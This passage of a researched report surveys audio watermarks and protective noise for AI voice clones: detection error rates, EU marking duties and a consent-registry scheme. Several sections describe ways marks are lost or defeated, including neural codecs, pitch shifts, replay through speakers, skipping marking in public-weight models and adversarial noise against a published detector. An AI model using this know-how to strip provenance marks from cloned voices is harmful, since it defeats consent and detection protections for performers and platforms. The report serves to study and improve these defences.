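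On unedited audio, the detector found every marked clip and flagged no unmarked ones. Across 15 conditions, most of them edits, it found 98% of marked clips and wrongly flagged 4% of unmarked ones. But San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold for each edit, which a platform could not do without knowing how a clip was edited. They note that even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a platform that handles a billion clips a day would have to review a million of them by hand.

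Genuine recordings may cause more false alarms than these figures suggest. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested AudioSeal at a threshold where it flagged 0.7% of the unmarked speech from one speech model and 4.3% of 1,000 human recordings. A different watermark, designed for that model, flagged only 0.5% of the human recordings.

### Which edits remove a mark

Ordinary compression does little harm to AudioSeal. The bigger problem is neural codecs, the compression networks that also cause errors in deepfake detectors. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) and *KeyBound* (2026), which each propose a new watermark, include AudioSeal in their comparisons:

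| Processing | Test | Marked clips found | Unmarked clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 or AAC | *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* | 100% | 0% |
| EnCodec | San Roman and colleagues | 98% | 1% |
| EnCodec | *KeyBound* | 85% | 58% |
| DAC, three settings | *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* | 55–91% | 0% |
| TiCodec | *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* | 0% | 0% |

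The two EnCodec results differ partly because *KeyBound* kept the threshold it had set on unedited audio. When it raised the threshold to bring false alarms back to the intended 1%, AudioSeal found only 9% of the marked clips. AudioSeal's detector had mostly been reacting to traces of the codec.

Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, explain that codecs are so damaging to watermarks because they save space by discarding information that people can't hear, which is the kind of information a watermark adds. The researchers expect that as both technologies improve, codecs will remove the watermarks. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that training a watermark to withstand one codec helps only partly with others.

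Changing the pitch is another easy way to lose a mark. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tested nine watermarks in *SoK* and found that a pitch shift could leave less than 60% of the message bits correct for every one of them, while the audio still sounded good. Guessing would get 50% right. This matters particularly for character voices, because a studio that raised the pitch of a licensed clone to play a cartoon mouse might remove the mark without meaning to.

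Playing a clip through a speaker and recording it again also removes most marks. In the same tests, the WavMark and Timbre watermarks kept most of their message at half a metre, but every mark failed at five metres. Wen and colleagues used only five clips per watermark, so the exact distance at which each mark fails is uncertain.

There is less evidence about speech mixed with music, as in most advertisements. Özer and colleagues added background noise with at most a hundredth of the power of the marked audio, and all four of their watermarks kept at least 98% of their bits. A soundtrack is often louder than that. When *KeyBound* added noise with a tenth of the audio's power, its detector wrongly flagged about 80% of unmarked clips as marked. Music might affect detection differently from noise, so a platform should test this before it relies on a mark in a finished advertisement.

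### Singing, whispering and silence

Adding a mark in the same way to every register does not guarantee that software can find it equally well in each. Özer and colleagues compared types of audio after applying edits that listeners could hear but would still accept:

| Watermark | Whole message recovered, speech | Whole message recovered, music |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 72% | 68% |
| SilentCipher | 62% | 49% |
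| Timbre | 78% | 78% |
| WavMark | 77% | 72% |

Most of these differences are small, although two of the watermarks had been trained only on speech. The music included opera and unaccompanied vocal groups, but also piano, guitar and orchestral recordings, so the averages are weak evidence of how well the watermarks work on a solo singer. Wen and colleagues tested the Timbre watermark on a collection of singing voices and found that it worked poorly even on unedited recordings.

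Quiet registers could be harder to watermark. AudioSeal's mark has to stay quiet relative to the speech, so in a near-silent passage it must be very faint. A whisper is also quiet, but its breathy noise covers a wide range of frequencies and might hide a mark fairly well. A half-second scream is loud but leaves little time for a mark. These are guesses, because none of these studies reports results for whispering or screaming, and nobody seems to have tested a watermark across a single performer's range.

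### Marks in a performer's own recordings

A performer can also watermark her own recordings before releasing them, in the hope that any clone made from them will carry the mark. This would cover every register she records, and finding the mark in a clone would be evidence that someone used her recordings, which is what matters under the consent view.

Timbre was designed to carry over into cloned speech. It repeats its message throughout the recording, and its training includes several of the steps that speech generators use to convert audio to a compact form and back. Wen and colleagues further trained text-to-speech models on marked recordings. The message could be recovered from the models' new speech with about 100% accuracy, presumably because the models had learned the mark as part of the voice. But when the researchers gave a marked clip to a zero-shot model, accuracy fell to about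 50%, no better than guessing. This is a serious gap because zero-shot cloning is the easier method for most users.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceMark*, try to close this gap by putting the mark into the features that a cloning model uses to represent the speaker. They report detection accuracy of over 95% after zero-shot cloning. But VoiceMark changes the recording more than AudioSeal does. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reports scores of 2.19 for VoiceMark and 4.37 for AudioSeal on PESQ, a measure of how close processed speech sounds to the original. San Roman and colleagues treat scores below 4 as a strong loss of quality. VoiceMark did well on a separate measure of naturalness, so its output may sound like good speech that differs audibly from the original. An actor who sells her voice might not accept that difference.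 VoiceMark also needs testing on character voices, because the speaker features it relies on change in those voices.

Watermarking genuine speech can also make a detector more likely to classify it as fake. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) added a watermark called PerTh to 100 real English recordings and ran them through a commercial deepfake detector. The share classified as fake rose from 4% to 13%, probably because the detector's developers had trained it on many synthetic clips with the same watermark. Another watermark, WavMark, caused no increase. Depending on the watermark, a performer who marks her recordings to protect them could therefore make platforms more likely to remove them.

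### Protective noise

Protective noise is meant to stop a clone from working. The performer's software makes small changes to a recording that people barely notice but that cause a cloning model to get the voice wrong. *CloneShield* (2025) calculates a single pattern of changes for several recordings of one speaker. A performer could in principle include recordings in several registers, though a shared pattern might protect each register less well.

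*SceneGuard* (2025) uses noise that people can hear but might expect, such as airport sounds behind speech recorded in an airport. The speech stayed easy to understand, and the protection survived MP3 compression and noise removal. Such noise could suit a video blog, but hardly an audiobook or a studio album. Protective noise also has to work against cloning models that don't exist yet, because the performer can't update a recording once other people have copies. *De-AntiFake* (2025) tested three kinds of protective noise against six cloning methods and found that the noise may fail, especially if the person cloning the voice cleans the recording first.

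Watermarks and protective noise can't protect recordings that have already been released. *LambdaMark* (2026), another watermark meant to survive cloning, assumes that a voice actor marks her recordings before anyone who wants to clone her voice obtains them. Hathaway's films are already on discs and hard drives. A studio could mark the copies it streams in future, but a user needs only a few seconds of an old copy to clone her voice. Performers with the longest careers, who often have the widest range on record, would benefit least.

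These methods don't cover human imitators either. A watermark in Bette Midler's records would not have carried over into Ula Hedwig's imitation of her, or into a model trained on that imitation.

### The duty to mark synthetic audio in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act has required companies that offer speech generators in the European Union to mark the output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to comply, and Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the duty now applies to them too. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Cobalt reports that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice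 on marking.

The duty covers both a stock voice and a clone of a star. A service that marked an unlicensed clone of Hathaway would have met this obligation, though she might still have a claim under other laws. "Machine-readable" is broader than "watermarked". A company could use a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored alongside the sound, to record that the file is synthetic, but Wen and colleagues point out that metadata is easy to strip.

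Platforms may have trouble reading all these marks. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a general detector on six watermarks and tested it on three others. Its AUC fell from 0.88 to about 0.63, and in one test it found only 9% of the marked clips. A platform would therefore need a separate detector for each company's watermark, or companies would have to agree on a shared one.

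### Joining a mark to a consent record

A watermark can carry a short message, and the message can point to a record of what the performer agreed to. *MerkleSpeech* (2026) describes a system of this general kind, in which software reads a message from the audio, looks up a record and checks the record's digital signature. For performers, the process could work like this:

1. An actress licenses her villain voice to a game studio for two years. The record states the character, the permitted uses and the end date.
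2. A registry signs the record and gives it a number.
3. The cloning service puts that number in the watermark of every clip it makes with the villain voice.
4. A platform that receives a complaint reads the number, finds the record and checks the signature.
5. The platform compares the terms with how the clip is being used.

Like the video game agreement, this lets the actress license each voice separately. The registry can also update the record when a licence ends, even though nobody can alter the mark in a clip that is already circulating.

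*MerkleSpeech* correctly read the message from 694 of 695 two-second pieces of unedited audiobook speech and wrongly verified none of 1.5 million other samples. One version also stores a fingerprint of the sound in the signed record, which makes it harder to copy a valid mark from a licensed clip onto an unlicensed one, because the new audio would not match the fingerprint.

The watermark's message has to be long enough to distinguish one licence from another. AudioSeal's message has 16 bits, enough for 65,536 numbers, but editing the audio causes errors in reading them. When San Roman and colleagues used 10,000 possible numbers and edited the audio, the software found the mark and read the right number in only 56% of clips. It read the wrong number in about 12% of the clips where it found a mark.

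Unmarked audio can also match a licence by accident if the software relies on the message alone. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) gives the chance that at least *k* of *n* random bits agree with one expected message:

P = [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits from *n*. If the software accepts at least 15 correct bits of 16, the chance is 17 in 65,536, or about 0.03%. With 1,000 active licences, the chance of matching at least one could reach 26%. A 64-bit message with up to four errors allowed would reduce this to less than one in a billion.

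Longer messages need more audio, however. At the rate Özer and colleagues used for AudioSeal, about 5.3 bits a second, a 64-bit message takes about 12 seconds. That is fine for narration, but a half-second video-game grunt would hold fewer than three bits. A developer could fit more bits into each second, but this would probably reduce the sound quality or make the watermark less durable. For very short sounds, the studio's files are likely to be a better record than a watermark.

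### Models with public weights

The consent scheme relies on the generator adding the mark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes AudioSeal as a method that marks audio after generation. Someone who runs a downloaded model can therefore skip that step and produce a clip with no mark or licence number.

Developers can build the mark into generation instead. *MusicMark* (2026) does this for a music generator, and its marks survived editing more consistently than marks added afterwards. Built-in marks would also be harder to skip, but a user with the weights and the code could still try to remove the part that inserts them. Developers could also train the public model entirely on marked speech, so that it reproduces the mark without a separate step, as the models trained on Timbre recordings did. Further training on unmarked speech might then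 gradually erase the mark, much as further training restored voices that a model had unlearned.

Publishing a watermark detector makes it easier to defeat. With access to AudioSeal's detector, San Roman and colleagues could add noise that raised its error rate by about 80% while the audio still sounded good. They recommend keeping the detector's weights secret. But a consent registry is most useful if performers, platforms and journalists can all check a clip. A registry could let them submit clips to a private detector through a website, though it would have to limit repeated queries from anyone trying to learn how to defeat it.

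The scheme is more promising for recognising licensed clones, because the people who make them want the mark to survive. If a deepfake detector flags a villain's voice in a game, the studio could show a valid record and the platform could leave the clip up. Someone who cloned the same voice on a home computer would have no record to show. But the actress's own old recordings have no mark either, so a platform can't treat a missing mark as evidence that a clip is an unlicensed clone.
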